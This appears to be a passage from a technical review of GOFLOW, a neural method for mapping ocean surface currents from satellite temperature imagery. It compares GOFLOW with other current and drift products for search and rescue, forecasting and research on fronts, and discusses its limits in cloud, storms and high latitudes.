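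Waves also carry water slightly forward, an effect called Stokes drift, because the water under each wave moves in a loop that doesn't quite close. In *Surface Stokes drift from compact drifting wave buoys*, Mironov, Collard and colleagues (2026) estimated this drift from 13,139 wave records in the north-east Atlantic and the western Mediterranean. The median drift was 0.081 m/s, or 7 km a day, and the median wind speed was 6.8 m/s. The estimate is uncertain because the shortest waves contribute a lot to the drift and the buoys couldn't measure them reliably.

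*Parametric wave spectrum models for prediction of Stokes drift profiles* (2026) puts Stokes drift at about a quarter of a small wave buoy's wind-related drift. But its predictions of the buoys' total speed were poor, with a correlation of only 0.32, probably because eddies, tides and large currents also moved the buoys. Neither wind and wave data nor a current map can replace the other.

Adding Stokes drift to GOFLOW's currents could count part of the waves' effect twice, because waves help to move the temperature patterns that GOFLOW uses to infer currents. But the network was trained on LLC4320, which doesn't simulate surface waves, so it hasn't learned to recognise their effect. Finding the right correction would require comparisons with floating objects.

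Rabault, Dagestad and Hope (2026), in *Simple data fusion from several ocean and atmosphere hindcast models*, tested how best to combine such data. They used a year of tracks from 173 small buoys in the North Atlantic, keeping 12 tracks for testing. Wind alone predicted the drift poorly, and currents from a single satellite product did better, but still not well. A weighted sum of several current and wind products did best, and a neural network with the same inputs did no better. On a standard skill score, where 1 is perfect, the sum scored 0.61 over two days, against 0.44 for the institute's usual method. The typical error in one hour's movement fell from 1.10 to 0.86 km.

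These were reconstructions of past drift, with better wind and current data than a rescuer would have at the time. But the approach suits GOFLOW, because Rabault and colleagues propose keeping several sets of weights so that a forecaster can switch when an input is missing. A forecaster could include GOFLOW under clear skies and switch to weights that leave it out when cloud arrives.

*Impact of geophysical fields on Deep Learning-based Lagrangian drift simulations* describes DriftNet, a network trained to predict the paths of real buoys over nine days. In the Gulf Stream, with model currents alone, the predicted positions ended an average of 118 km from the true ones. Adding wind increased the error to 136 km, while adding sea surface temperature reduced it to 103 km. But these buoys still had their drogues, so wind and waves affected them much less than they would a person or an oil slick.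 The result is therefore only weak evidence against including wind when predicting how those drift.

The temperature result is encouraging for GOFLOW because it suggests that temperature patterns contain information about the Gulf Stream that existing ocean-current products lack. But in the study's fully simulated test, adding temperature made the Gulf Stream predictions worse.

Adding a fixed fraction of the wind to the current is not enough to predict how some floating material drifts. In *Learning effective Sargassum transport dynamics from limited drifter observations*, Beron-Vera, Morell and colleagues (2026) studied buoys placed in mats of floating seaweed near Puerto Rico and in the Gulf Stream. They trained networks to correct the tracks predicted by an existing current product, using the speed, acceleration, vorticity and divergence of both the water and the air. These quantities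 provided useful information that the currents alone did not. GOFLOW's finer vorticity and divergence might improve such corrections, though noise in them could cancel the benefit.

*Drift Field Net* shows that even forecasts of currents have much room for improvement. Its network takes 12 days of sea surface height, temperature and wind and forecasts the next seven days of currents in the north-east Pacific. Training adjusts the network to make virtual buoys in its currents follow real ones. After a week, its average position error was 61 km, compared with 80 km for an operational ocean model. The operational model was barely better than assuming that the buoys hadn't moved, which gave an error of 81 km. The network's currents were also weaker than the operational model's, perhaps because predicting a short track risks a smaller error than predicting a long one in the wrong direction. Its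 developers want to add wind and wave forecasts next.

A GOFLOW map shows the current at only one time, so a searcher who assumes the current will stay the same can soon be looking in the wrong place. For example, an inertial current of 0.2 m/s at 38 degrees north that is flowing east will carry an object in a circle. After half a circle, which takes 9.7 hours, the object is 4.4 km south of where it started. A searcher who assumed a constant current would expect it 7 km east of the start, an error of about 8 km.

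Searches today are best based on an operational model's currents combined with wind and wave forecasts, because these are available in any weather and extend into the future. An hourly GOFLOW map could show when the edge of the Gulf Stream is in the wrong place in the model. It would help most with spills and missing vessels in clear weather, and least during a storm.

### Ocean forecasting

Forecasters need data quickly, along with an estimate of the error in the data. The forecast model uses that estimate to decide how much weight to give each measurement. GOFLOW's public maps don't include one, and an average error from a test wouldn't be enough, because the errors probably vary with nearby cloud, the strength of the temperature contrast and the direction of the front. A forecaster who trusted every pixel equally could add false eddies to the model.

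More surface detail may also improve a forecast less than expected. Martin and colleagues note that a physics-based model using SWOT's data still resolved features only down to about 70 km, possibly because surface measurements poorly constrain small motions beneath the surface. The model can quickly lose a small eddy if the water underneath doesn't match it.

Learned forecasts don't need a complete model of the deep ocean. *ORCAst* (Garcia, Larroche and colleagues) trained a network on satellite and buoy data to forecast surface currents around the world for a week. *Drift Field Net* uses a version of the same network. In a simulated test, its forecasts resolved features of about 103 km on the first day and 191 km on the seventh. Altimetry already provides most of the information at those scales, so altimeter data are still the most useful of these sources for a forecast several days ahead.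 GOFLOW contributes more over the first day or so, especially for inertial currents and the position of strong fronts.

### Research on fronts

Researchers who study fronts can tolerate a long delay, but they need fine detail and ageostrophic flow, so AVISO and NeurOST are useful mainly for showing the larger eddies around a front. GOFLOW is the best choice for watching a front sharpen, meander or respond to a change in wind during a clear day. GenLLC is better for totals over a whole region, such as energy transfer, because its maps have no gaps and the spread among them indicates the uncertainty. Researchers can use SWOT's heights to check the shape and position of eddies in GOFLOW's maps, since GOFLOW doesn't use those heights. They are a weaker check on GenLLC, which uses them as input, unless researchers hold back some of the passes.

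Anyone who averages GOFLOW's maps should correct for their bias towards fair weather. A simple method is to group the maps by wind speed and weight each group by how often that wind occurs. If strong winds blow 20 percent of the time but account for only 5 percent of the usable maps, each of those maps should count four times as much as in a plain average. This method can't correct for the worst storms if there are no clear images of them, and the few clear hours in windy weather may be unusual. GenLLC's wind-related bias would need a similar check.

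### How far GOFLOW has spread

GOFLOW is still a regional research method. The public maps in *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* cover only the Gulf Stream region, and the team has not released global maps or a live feed.

Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the network is small and LLC4320 already covers the world. The team would need to retrain the network on a wider range of latitudes and currents, and adapt it to each satellite's pixels. GenLLC's results are somewhat encouraging, because in a simulated test it recovered the direction and seasonal pattern of the energy transfer in the Ring Path, which lay outside its training region. But GenLLC used height data, while GOFLOW would have only temperature.

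Even a global GOFLOW would leave large areas blank. Geostationary satellites see the ocean at too shallow an angle beyond about 60 degrees of latitude, and persistent cloud hides much of the Southern Ocean well north of 60°S. An operational service would also need to mark unreliable pixels automatically and keep working when a satellite fails. A live feed for the Gulf Stream, with a cloud flag and an error estimate for every pixel, would be a sensible first step because forecasters could compare it with buoys each day before relying on it.
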